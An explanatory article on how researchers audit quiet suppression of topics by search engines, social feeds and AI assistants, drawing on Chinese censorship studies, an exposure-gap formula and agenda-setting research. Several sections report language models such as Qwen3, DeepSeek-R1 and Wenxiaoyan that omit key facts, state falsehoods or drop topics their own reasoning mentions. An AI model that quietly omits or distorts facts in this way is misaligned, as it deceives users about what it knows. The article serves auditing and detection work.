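# How to detect quiet topic suppression by search engines, feeds and AI assistants

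## What quiet topic suppression is and what an audit must measure

Quiet topic suppression occurs when a search engine, social media feed or AI assistant reduces how much people see of a subject without telling them, while still responding to them. Users have little reason to look elsewhere because they get an ordinary list of links, an ordinary feed or a fluent paragraph, instead of a sign of outright blocking such as an error message or a blank page. Researchers who try to detect quiet suppression from outside the company call their studies audits.

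Suppose someone uses a search engine, a feed and an AI assistant to find out what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing. On the mainland China version of Microsoft Bing, a search for "TAM students" (TAM is short for Tiananmen) returns only authorised websites, mostly those of the Chinese government and state media, according to *Missing Links* (2023) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group. Human Rights Watch's *Targeting TikTok's Privacy Alone Misses Larger Issue* (2020) describes how two people testing TikTok in October 2019 uploaded clips of "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of a line of army tanks. One clip was visible only to the account holder. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 language models,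 made by the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes refuse questions about the protests, but also answer with falsehoods or leave out the key facts.

### Definition and boundaries

Quiet suppression means reducing how much of a topic users see, without telling them, while still giving a response. Auditors measure this exposure by views, rank, share of search results or share of an answer, depending on the system. The definition doesn't depend on motive, because a faulty filter can reduce exposure as much as deliberate censorship can.

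A refusal falls outside the definition because the user can see it and act on it. Someone who gets no results on one platform may try another, which Citizen Lab suggests is one reason operators prefer subtler methods. Announced moderation falls outside it too. The Chinese microblogging site Weibo displays a notice when it blocks a search, and Google may remove single pages that are illegal in the user's country, which Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* contrasts with keyword rules covering whole subjects. Whether moderation counts as quiet depends on what the company has disclosed. TikTok's reduction of visibility was quiet because its community guidelines once listed removal and account closure as penalties without mentioning reduced visibility, though moderators apparently used it, as *TikTok a kaleidoscope of visuals, data and legal questions* from HIIG, an internet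 research institute in Berlin, pointed out.

Ignorance can look like suppression in an assistant. A model cannot report a fact it never learned, and some refusals are worded as a lack of information about a politician. Repeating the question helps distinguish the two. Casademunt and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question, and Qwen3 occasionally gave the correct facts, so the information was in the model. If all ten answers had been wrong, the result would have been harder to interpret.

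When a feed shows little of a topic, the usual innocent explanation is low public interest. In 2019 the German news site netzpolitik.org asked TikTok why the app showed so little of the Hong Kong protests. According to the site's investigation, *Cheerfulness and censorship*, a spokeswoman replied that users "mainly upload and watch short and entertaining videos". That may have been true, but only data on uploads and viewing could test it.

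Ordinary relevance ranking is the hardest case to distinguish from suppression, since every ranked list puts something at the bottom. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy organisation, notes that no item has a "natural" position in a feed. A low rank is therefore weak evidence of suppression on its own. It is stronger evidence when the topic does worse than a control topic, one that nobody has a motive to suppress. This comparison helps because a change that lowers all topics alike, such as an app redesign, will lower the control topic too.

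The vocabulary for how suppression works comes largely from research on China. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts divided Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear threatens people with punishment, so it works only on those who know about the threat. Friction makes information harder or slower to reach without blocking it completely, and Roberts likens it to a tax. Examples include blocked foreign websites that people can still reach with special software and, as she explained in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, reordered search results. Flooding means publishing large amounts of other material to dilute a topic or draw attention away from it. Friction and flooding can both pass unnoticed, but they leave different traces in data. When a feed buries or removes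 posts on a topic, users see fewer of them, whereas flooding can leave every post in place and lower only the topic's share of the total.

Hard censorship is an outright refusal, an error message or an empty result. Soft censorship is a response that leaves out some sources, facts or viewpoints. Citizen Lab uses these terms for search, where the soft form limits results to authorised sources. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models, where the soft form omits notable elements from an answer. Quiet suppression includes soft censorship without a notice, as well as low ranking and flooding, which make material harder to find without removing it. An unexplained empty results page counts as hard censorship, but a user may well conclude that no such pages exist.

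### Why counting refusals is not enough

An audit that only counts how many sensitive queries a system blocks can miss quiet suppression. Citizen Lab tested 18,863 names of notable people on Bing in China and found that Bing restricted searches for 189 of them. In every case, Bing limited the sources of the results instead of returning an empty page, so such an audit would have found no blocked names.

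An experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows a similar shortfall for assistants. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the model to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics, it returned an error or a blank. For another 72, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Counting refusals would have detected only 12 of these 84 cases, and would also have missed every answer that addressed the topic but left part of it out. Keyword matching is a crude test because it would wrongly flag an answer that discussed the topic without using its keywords. But neither pattern appeared for the 20 control topics, which included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

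Counting refusals can also overstate political suppression. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may also decline a prompt because of safety rules or limited knowledge. The study covers only explicit refusals and explicitly excludes omission and selective framing. That scope is reasonable for studying refusals, but refusal counts are a poor basis for ranking assistants by openness. In tests by Noels and colleagues, Baidu's assistant Wenxiaoyan would have ranked well on that measure because it refused few questions about Chinese political figures, yet it had a high rate of omissions about them.

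### The missing reference

An auditor who says that a topic gets too little exposure is comparing it with the exposure it would have had without suppression, which nobody observes. The company may be able to estimate that exposure by switching off a filter for some users, but outsiders have to estimate it by comparing the system with something else, called the reference. There are five main options for the reference, and each can produce a misleading estimate.

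- The same system at an earlier date. This keeps the company and most of the users constant. It requires someone to have recorded the system before the change, and it cannot reveal suppression that was there from the start. News also moves on, so a topic may fade for its own reasons.
- Another system, such as a rival search engine or a panel of other assistants. The rival may serve different users or suppress topics of its own. Noels and colleagues treat a point as expected when at least 80% of models mention it, and they warn that their mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by models from elsewhere.
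- The same system in another language or region. This works for Bing, which applied the restrictions only to users in mainland China. The other seven platforms that Citizen Lab examined restricted searches for users everywhere, so a comparison of Baidu in Beijing with Baidu in Toronto would have shown no gap.
- The supply of available material. An auditor can compare the share of uploaded videos that concern a topic with the share of views those videos receive. Supply is itself open to suppression, though. If a platform deletes posts, or people stop writing them out of fear, supply and exposure fall together and the gap disappears.
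- The system's own reasoning. Where a model prints its reasoning, a fact that appears there and is absent from the answer was available to the model. This says nothing about facts that are missing from both, and it is no help with search engines or feeds.

An auditor can use several of these comparisons at once. If a topic's visibility looks low compared with an earlier date, a rival system and the supply of posts, no single flaw in the list above explains all three results.

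### A formula for the exposure gap

Most of these comparisons fit one formula. Let E be a topic's share of exposure in the audited system and R its share in the reference. Write t for the topic under suspicion and c for a control topic. The exposure gap D is

D = [ln E(t) − ln R(t)] − [ln E(c) − ln R(c)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first bracket compares the suspected topic with its reference. The second does the same for the control topic, and subtracting it removes any difference between the two systems that affects both topics in proportion. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a halving and a doubling lie equally far from zero. A negative D means that the topic has less exposure than expected.

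Suppose the suspected topic makes up 0.8% of what users see in the audited feed and 2% in the reference, while the control topic makes up 9% and 10%. The first bracket is ln(0.8/2), about −0.92, and the second is ln(9/10), about −0.11, so D is about −0.81. Raising e to the power D gives 0.44, which means the topic has 44% of the expected exposure, or 56% less than expected. The same result follows without logarithms. The control topic has 90% of its reference share, so the suspected topic should have 90% of 2%, which is 1.8%. Its actual share, 0.8%, is 44% of that.

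What D means depends on the control topic. If the suspected topic is a protest and the control is cooking, a negative D may show only that the feed ranks entertainment above politics. A protest in a country whose government has no influence over the company would be a better control, and several such controls would be better than one.

The formula does not detect flooding. Suppose a feed of 1,000 posts has 20 on the suspected topic and 100 on the control topic, and 1,500 posts about something else are added. The suspected topic falls from 2% to 0.8%, as in the example above. The control topic also falls, from 10% to 4%, so the two brackets cancel and D is zero. An auditor who suspects flooding should report the first bracket separately and examine the added posts. If they all carry the topic's own hashtag, measuring exposure within that hashtag will reveal them.

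Rare topics also need large samples. If each system supplies 1,000 independently sampled items, a 0.8% share is only eight items. The standard error of D is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of the four counts (here 8, 20, 90 and 100), or about 0.44. The 95% range for D runs from roughly −1.68 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with no gap at all. With 10,000 items from each system, the range narrows to between 42% and 66% less exposure. If the topic never appears, D is undefined because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The auditor can still give an upper limit, since no appearances in 1,000 items is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%.

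These ranges assume that the items are independent, but videos from the same account seldom are, because they reach many of the same followers. For example, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) followed 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts on three contested topics and recorded their reach every hour. Pooling the data, as earlier studies had done, gave a difference in reach between the political sides with a p-value below 10^−140, so chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large if the observations were independent. Comparing accounts instead gave effects close to zero and no significant difference on any topic. An auditor who relied on the pooled result would have confidently reported suppression that probably did not exist.

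### Lower exposure, cause and intent

A sound value of D supports only the claim that exposure is lower than the reference would predict. The claims that the system caused the shortfall and that someone intended it each need their own evidence, but public accusations often treat all three as one.

To show that a system caused a gap in coverage, an auditor has to rule out outside explanations. Tech Policy Press' *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes how attackers knocked Venezuelan news sites offline by overloading them with traffic. A search engine could then show less of those sites' reporting with no change to its ranking rules. Experiments give better evidence than observed gaps. Researchers can upload matched videos that differ only in topic, or run dummy accounts that imitate users and record what the feed shows them. The Tank Man clip was a tiny experiment of this kind.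 Its owner could see it but other people could not, so neither low supply nor low interest explains the result. TikTok also confirmed to Human Rights Watch that it had restricted the clip.

TikTok said it had restricted the clip "incorrectly", under guidelines about identifiable military information, and later reinstated it. Measurements of exposure cannot establish whether that was the real reason. Internal rules, instructions and staff testimony are more direct evidence of intent. *Cheerfulness and censorship* drew on a source at TikTok and on moderation rules that included a "visible to self" label, which hides a video from everyone except the person who posted it. TikTok confirmed that the label existed but denied moderating on the basis of political orientation. Earlier guidelines seen by the Guardian had restricted videos that mentioned Tiananmen Square, and TikTok said it had revised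 them in May 2019, according to Business Insider's *Internal documents showed TikTok censoring topics that would anger China*. The Tank Man test came five months later. That timing is consistent with either a moderator's mistake or continued use of the old policy.

There is usually less evidence about intent for language models. Noels and colleagues say intent is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" without requiring it. They cite earlier work by Ahmed and Knockel, who found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when it was in Traditional Chinese. A model can learn this difference from censored training text without its developer deciding to suppress anything.

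Even a deliberate rule can suppress something its author did not intend to suppress. Weibo limited searches for the nineteenth-century Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski to posts from verified accounts. Citizen Lab traced the restriction to two characters in the Chinese spelling of his name that also spell "Winnie", as in Winnie-the-Pooh, a mocking nickname for Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

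## Friction and flooding on the Chinese internet

The Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, is easy to get around. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports that in 2015 Chinese internet users had more than a dozen tools for bypassing it, priced from nothing to $25 a month, and that no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. It cites an earlier estimate that about 3% of users regularly bought such a tool. Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that these gaps suit the government. Even a small expense or inconvenience keeps most people away from a subject, because few will make an effort to get information they don't know they are missing. The few who do end up on foreign sites, cut off from the wider public they would need to reach to have much political influence.

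### Why a small cost is enough

Roberts treats internet users as people with little time and too much to read. They open a page if they expect it to be worth the trouble, and someone who has never heard of an event doesn't expect to gain anything by looking it up. If a page loads slowly or requires extra software, most people switch to something else, because the internet offers so many alternatives. People are more persistent in a crisis, when they want news badly enough to work for it.

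*Censored* analyses a 2015 survey of urban residents that fits this account. Only 5% had ever bypassed the firewall, and many didn't know it was possible. Of the 60% who had used the internet, about half knew that the firewall existed and that people could get around it. Those who had never bypassed it mostly said they had no reason to or didn't know how. Few cited fear, but that finding is weaker than the others because people may hesitate to admit fear to an interviewer.

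Comparing mainland China with Hong Kong, where the firewall did not apply, gives a rough idea of how much friction can reduce the use of a blocked site. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) estimated from location tags that about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day in 2014, against 1.7% in Hong Kong. The rate was about 65 times higher in Hong Kong, even though the two places have a similar culture and written language. Some of the difference probably reflects habit and the appeal of mainland platforms such as Weibo, which became popular partly because foreign ones were blocked.

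Weekends provide a cleaner test because the day an event falls on usually has little to do with its importance. Fewer moderators work at weekends, so posts written on a Friday survive longer before deletion. Roberts found that discussion of sensitive events also lasted longer when the events happened at a weekend. Slower deletion is a plausible cause, although people also have more free time to post at weekends.

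### What happens when people notice

Friction is much less effective once people recognise it as censorship. In one study in *Censored*, Roberts paired similar social media users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had deleted. Those whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In a separate experiment, people who saw a block page when they tried to read an article were more likely to keep looking for information on its topic, and less likely afterwards to support internet regulation. Among students Chen and Yang were tracking in April 2016, those who realised that China had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders spent significantly more time on the magazine's site.

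A much larger reaction followed when China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October that were tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone still posting from the mainland after the block had to be using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad. The average number of people posting each day in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376. Instagram therefore lost almost half its active users in China, while the other 53% got around the block.

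Many of them had probably never done so before. VPN Express, one of the apps they could use, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump similarly, which counts against the idea that people joined to follow the protests.

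Most of the newcomers had not come for politics, and almost 80% of the first accounts they followed were in entertainment or sport. But readers also opened blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages more often in the days after the block, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and on Chinese leaders. Those counts cover readers worldwide, so they can't show how much of the increase came from the mainland.

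Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People who bypass censorship to keep up a habit gain access to everything else the same firewall blocks. The effect differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it, because Instagram itself lost users.

The political effect was weaker per person but lasted for years. Roughly six times as many people as usual joined Twitter in the week after the block. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, about three times as many people from that group discussed his death as would be expected from a normal week's sign-ups, so the average newcomer was about half as likely as other users to take part.

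Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no close substitute and people face little risk of punishment for evading the block. Google's decline in China was gradual. After a dispute in 2010, the government slowed the service for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have weaned users off it without giving them a reason to buy a VPN at any one moment.

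### Free access for students in Beijing

The Instagram users already wanted something that was blocked. Chen and Yang tested what people without a habit of seeking out blocked content do when access becomes easy and free. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities, set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship, and randomly divided the rest. About two-thirds received a fast, premium tool free for 18 months. About two-thirds, including some students with the tool and some without it, received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Encouragement alone made almost no difference to students' answers.

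Access alone had little effect. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. Students were evidently reading the researchers' messages, because 86% of those who won a free premium account on Youku, a Chinese video site, activated it within a week. Students who kept using the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. About half of their time on foreign websites went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where encryption hid what they looked at. Some of it may have been political.

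For the first two months, the encouragement consisted of newsletters that introduced students to blocked news sites and explained that these often covered sensitive events differently from the domestic press. Students' reading did not change. They then received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Average reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the tool.

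The increase continued after the payments ended. Over the following year, students with both access and encouragement read the site for 3.4 minutes a week more than those with access alone, counting students who never activated the tool as zero. The difference was modest, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. Students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading was 157% above its usual level in the week of the Panama Papers leak in April 2016, after the quizzes had ended. By the end of the experiment, 23% of them had paid to renew their access.

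Students with access and encouragement were also 42.4% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement. Almost no one in any group claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest the researchers had made up, so guessing or showing off does not explain the difference.

Chen and Yang's preferred explanation for why the students had not looked before is that they underestimated what foreign news would tell them, and reading it changed their minds. The students who had been encouraged to read it came to trust foreign outlets more and to expect more new information from them. Habit may have contributed too, as the experiment was not designed to separate its effect from that of underestimating the news. Fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of censorship at the start. Fear is also an unlikely main reason,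 because a payment of $2.50 would hardly overcome a serious fear of the state, and most participants used the tool to view pornography at least once although they knew that it logged their browsing.

This refines Roberts's argument by showing that people can know censorship exists and still have a poor idea of what it hides. However, the sample consisted of students at selective universities, who may differ from other Chinese citizens in either direction. They were more curious and technically able than most people, but many came from families that did well under the existing system.

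### Who wrote the flood

Chinese internet users had long suspected the government of paying people to pose as ordinary commenters, and called them the 50-cent party after a rumoured fee of 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) per post. Some estimates put their number as high as two million, but nobody had a reliable way to identify their posts.

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published leaked emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails and their attachments. The people who wrote the posts had sent copies to the office to claim credit for completed assignments, so the researchers did not have to guess authorship from style. They traced 99.3% of the posts to more than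 200 government offices, including a tax bureau, a sports bureau and a court. They found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any other fee, per post.

The estimates depend on the archive being genuine. King and colleagues checked names, phone numbers, accounts and individual posts against outside sources, and all matched. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* also responded to an early draft with an editorial defending "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. The researchers read that as tacit confirmation.

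King and colleagues first examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent party. About 65% of these taunted foreign countries or argued for the government's side. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, none did either. Around 80% of the leaked posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, which most observers had not expected. A detector trained on the accused users' posts would therefore have learned to find the wrong people.

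Staff might have reported only their most presentable posts to the office, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts from 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails, whether or not the posts had been reported. Cheerleading made up 51% of these posts, a smaller share than in the emails, and argument made up 6%, a larger share. The emailed posts were therefore somewhat more flattering than the full set, but argument was still rare.

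To identify government commenters outside Zhanggong without leaked emails, King and colleagues looked for accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a post from a county government's Weibo account. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading. Some ordinary people also fit that description, so the researchers sent private messages asking account holders whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance" or online commenting. Of those who replied, 59% of the suspected commenters said yes, as did 57% of known commenters from the leak and 19% of a random sample of other users. The 40-point gap between suspected commenters and other users is good evidence that the rule identifies real commenters. The claim that it identifies almost nobody else is less certain, because only 6.5% of people replied and the researchers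 kept the sample size secret to protect participants.

### The estimate of 448 million posts

King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts in 2013. The calculation has four steps.

1. The archive contained 30,215 posts from a single year. It named 202 Weibo accounts of the low-follower type, but the researchers found 1,031 in the district. Multiplying the posts by 1,031/202 gives 154,216 for Zhanggong.
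2. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, assuming the national urban rate of 62%. That makes 0.531 posts per user.
3. Jiangxi province had about 20.05 million internet users by the same method, which gives 10.65 million posts.
4. Scaling up from Jiangxi to China's 617.58 million internet users gives 448 million.

The last step inconsistently divides Jiangxi's posts by 14.68 million users instead of 20.05 million, which raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255 posts per user. Using 0.531 throughout gives about 328 million posts, or 27% fewer. A larger uncertainty is whether one district represents the country, and the researchers could not express this as a margin of error. Zhanggong was part of an early Communist base area, and its officials may have been unusually keen on posts about martyrs or on posting in general.

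According to the article, the government fabricated about one in every 178 of the roughly 80 billion posts made each year on commercial social media. That ratio counts all 448 million fabricated posts, but the researchers estimate that more than half of those appeared on government websites. The remaining 212 million make up about one in 377 posts on commercial sites. At that density, fabricated posts could crowd out a subject only if many of them appeared at once.

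### Bursts, and what they were for

Eight bursts account for at least 35,000 of the 43,757 leaked posts, or about four-fifths. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when Chinese families honour their dead. Others coincided with political meetings, a new holiday for martyrs and a campaign for President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan.

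The best evidence of distraction comes from the summer of 2013, after riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang. At 5:30 p.m., the Zhanggong office circulated three popular posts about Xinjiang and identified the incident as terrorism. By 8:00 it had told the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as the China Dream and local economic development. The burst eventually reached 1,100 posts. Another 3,500 posts on various subjects appeared around the time of a 2014 explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital.

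The scheduled bursts are harder to interpret. King and colleagues point out that officials expect protests during festivals and political meetings, and that Qingming can draw attention to those who died in 1989. But a propaganda office with no interest in distraction would also post about martyrs at Qingming, because it is a day for honoring them. The researchers accept that some of the activity may be routine propaganda, and they did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

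Their interpretation relies on an earlier study of what Chinese censors delete. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which posts were later removed. Posts that harshly criticized the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than other posts. Censors concentrated on subjects that might lead people to gather in the street. For example, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes how posts about the artist Ai Weiwei, and the censorship of those posts, rose sharply after police arrested him in April 2011. Together, the two studies suggest that the government ignores complaints, which help it judge how local officials are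 performing, and acts against anything that might start a protest.

That conclusion rests on published posts, so it leaves out those that platforms filtered before publication and those that people decided not to write. King and colleagues noted in 2017 that censorship varies by platform, place and time, because internet companies carry out most of it. Later evidence from search also casts doubt on the idea that criticism is generally tolerated. The Weibo rule that caught the violinist Wieniawski, which Citizen Lab documented in 2023, targeted a joke about Xi Jinping and had no obvious connection with protest. Officials may tolerate complaints about policy more readily than ridicule of the top leader, or the rules may have tightened in the intervening decade.

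### What each method leaves in the data

Friction and flooding look different to an auditor. For example, suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them about a local protest. Its 100 committed users seek out the protest and read five posts about it each. Its 900 casual users each read 20 posts from the general stream, so on average they see two about the protest.

Under friction, the platform moves the protest posts to a separate page that takes extra effort to reach. The 90 committed users and 45 casual users who make the effort read as many protest posts as before. Under flooding, the platform changes nothing, but someone adds 1,000 posts about other things.

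| Measure | Before | Friction | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the protest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Protest's share of posts | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Protest views by committed users | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Protest views by casual users | 1,800 | 90 | 900 |

Friction leaves the posts untouched but removes 95% of views by casual readers and only 10% of those by committed readers. An auditor would miss this by counting posts or by asking activists whether they could still find the protest. Test accounts therefore need to behave like people who aren't looking for the subject. Friction also changes the makeup of the audience. Hobbs and Roberts found that, before the Instagram block, mainland Twitter users posted more about politics and technology than Weibo users did, and only 39% of the Twitter users had set their accounts to Chinese.

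Under flooding, casual users see half as much of the protest because they still read only 20 posts each. Deleting 53 of the protest posts would also lower the protest's share of posts to about 5%, so an auditor needs the number of protest posts as well as their share to identify the cause. A steady number with a falling share suggests flooding or a busy news day, while a falling number suggests deletion or people losing interest.

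The added posts help to distinguish a flood from a busy day. Zhanggong's posts came in bursts, and the burst after the Shanshan riots included hundreds on unrelated subjects. A search for accounts with few followers would have missed most of the flood, because only 689 of the 43,757 leaked posts came from Weibo accounts with few followers. A jump in new accounts is another possible clue. The district's commenters created an average of 7.7 accounts a month, but 156 in February 2014, when Xi told officials to get a better grip on online opinion. For newspapers, Roberts measured how similar stories were and compared the near-copies with leaked propaganda instructions. Each of these signs has innocent explanations, since genuine news also produces bursts and newspapers often reprint the same agency report. King and colleagues could trust their rule for finding commenters because they had tested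 it on accounts whose owners they already knew.

### Ranking systems and assistants

None of these studies tested a ranking algorithm or an AI assistant, but some of their findings should carry over better than others. Roberts's account of friction rests on how readers behave, so it should apply no matter who or what makes information harder to reach. A result on the third page of a search engine takes more effort to reach than one at the top, and people with little interest in the subject will be the first to give up. An assistant that leaves out a fact may discourage them even more, because a finished paragraph gives them no particular reason to ask a follow-up question, while a list of links at least offers other pages to try.

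Backlash like that against the Instagram block is less likely when a platform quietly suppresses a topic. Millions of people used Instagram every day and noticed the block at once. A gradual drop in ranking is closer to the slowing of Google. An auditor should not expect large numbers of users to leave or complain, or treat their silence as evidence that nothing has changed.

The effect of flooding depends on how the ranking system treats the extra posts. If it gives little weight to accounts with ten followers, a thousand posts from such accounts may reach almost nobody. If it rewards sudden activity, the same posts could reach far more people. An audit of a ranked feed should therefore measure views where possible, instead of counting posts. An assistant has no stream of posts to dilute, but a flood could still affect the web pages it retrieves or its training data.

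Many of the clues in the Chinese studies existed because people did the work. Moderators took weekends off, and officials emailed proof of their assignments. An automated filter leaves neither clue, so a platform could still be suppressing topics even if enforcement stays constant through the weekend.

The Beijing experiment raises a harder problem for feeds that learn from clicks. Such a feed may show little of a subject because few people click on it, and few may click because they have seen too little of it to know whether it interests them. Low engagement is then a poor reference for a company to cite as proof of low demand, since it partly results from low exposure. Judged by their browsing before the quizzes, the students in Beijing had almost no interest in foreign news, but four quizzes worth $10 in total changed that for more than a year.

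## Measuring which issues reach public attention

Communication researchers began measuring which subjects reach the public decades before online feeds existed. They use the term agenda setting for the media's influence on which issues people think are important, rather than on what people think about those issues. Here, an agenda is a ranking of issues by prominence. McCombs stresses in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that the word doesn't imply that newsrooms are pursuing a goal, since the ranking results from countless daily decisions by many journalists.

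### The Chapel Hill study

McCombs and Shaw (1972) ran the first empirical study of agenda setting during the 1968 US presidential election, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They interviewed 100 undecided voters, who were therefore likely to be open to campaign news. Each voter named the main problems the government should work on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The researchers grouped the answers into broad issues, such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights, and counted how many voters named each one.

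They then sorted political stories from the newspapers, news magazines and television networks that served the town into the same categories. They used length and position to separate major items from minor ones, because a front-page lead gets more attention than a short item inside the paper. The correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' concerns was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

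This agreement doesn't show that the media caused the voters' concerns. Editors may have covered what people already worried about, or editors and voters may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War and that year's riots. A single round of interviews cannot separate these explanations. The voters' ranking was also an average, and *Who Is Affecting Who* points out that this hides differences between individuals. If half of a town cares only about war and the other half only about crime, the town's average will match a newspaper that covers both equally, although no reader shares the newspaper's priorities.

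More than 300 studies followed, and McCombs reports that the vast majority of comparisons between media and public rankings gave correlations of 0.50 or higher. The results ranged from 0.39 for newspapers in a Japanese mayoral election to 0.90 for the leading daily in Pamplona, Spain. A correlation of 0.5 between a feed and public concern is therefore not unusual.

### Comparing coverage with events

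Funkhouser (1973), in *The Issues of the Sixties*, compared news coverage with both public opinion and actual conditions. Coverage and opinion moved together. McCombs gives a correlation of 0.78 between news magazine coverage in the 1960s and answers to the Gallup poll's question about the most important problem facing the country. But Funkhouser questioned whether the media gave a useful picture of what was really happening. A companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, suggested that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve attention when they received it.

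An outside reference matters because news coverage can shape public concern. In 1994, crime became the top problem in US polls for the first time. According to Loo, in *Creating a Crime Wave*, an unprecedented wave of news coverage caused the change while crime was falling. An auditor who compared the news only with public concern that year would have found close agreement and no sign of distortion. Comparing either one with crime statistics would have shown a mismatch.

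Statistics such as burglary counts and unemployment rates work best for following one issue over time. They have no common unit for comparing different issues, because nobody can say how many burglaries deserve as much coverage as a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment.

### Altered news broadcasts

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder tested whether coverage changes people's priorities by editing the news they watched. For $20 each, residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut watched what they believed was the previous evening's national news on four consecutive days. The researchers had removed some stories from the recordings and inserted real ones from an archive. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

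In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in US defence, while 15 others saw no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second place in the first group's ranking and kept its position in the other group's. In the second experiment, each of three groups saw extra stories about one subject (defence, pollution or inflation) and none about the other two. Pollution rose from fifth to second place in the group that saw pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth in the group that saw defence stories. Inflation received the most airtime, 21 minutes, but its importance rating didn't change significantly. Participants had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 on average, which left little room for an increase.

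The groups were small, and the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people instead of individuals, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Defence rose in both experiments, which makes the direction of the effects more credible.

Coverage also affected how viewers judged President Jimmy Carter. In the second experiment, viewers' opinions of his record on defence correlated with their overall ratings of him at 0.88 among those who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. Hiding a subject may therefore protect a leader who has handled it badly, even if nobody's opinion of how he handled it changes.

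However, the experiments are better evidence about the effects of adding coverage than of removing it. The comparison group in the first experiment went four days without a defence story and still ranked defence as highly as before. People may take longer than that to stop worrying about something, so an auditor shouldn't expect public concern to drop as soon as a feed hides a topic.

### Randomly timed news stories

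King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran experiments outside the laboratory with 48 mostly small US news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news and randomly chose one for the outlets to publish their stories, usually on the Tuesday. The outlets carried on as usual in the other week.

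Editors normally publish when an issue is already attracting interest, so discussion might have risen without the stories. The Chapel Hill study could not rule this out. In this experiment the publication week was random, so any consistent difference between the paired weeks had to come from the stories and the outlets' usual promotion of them.

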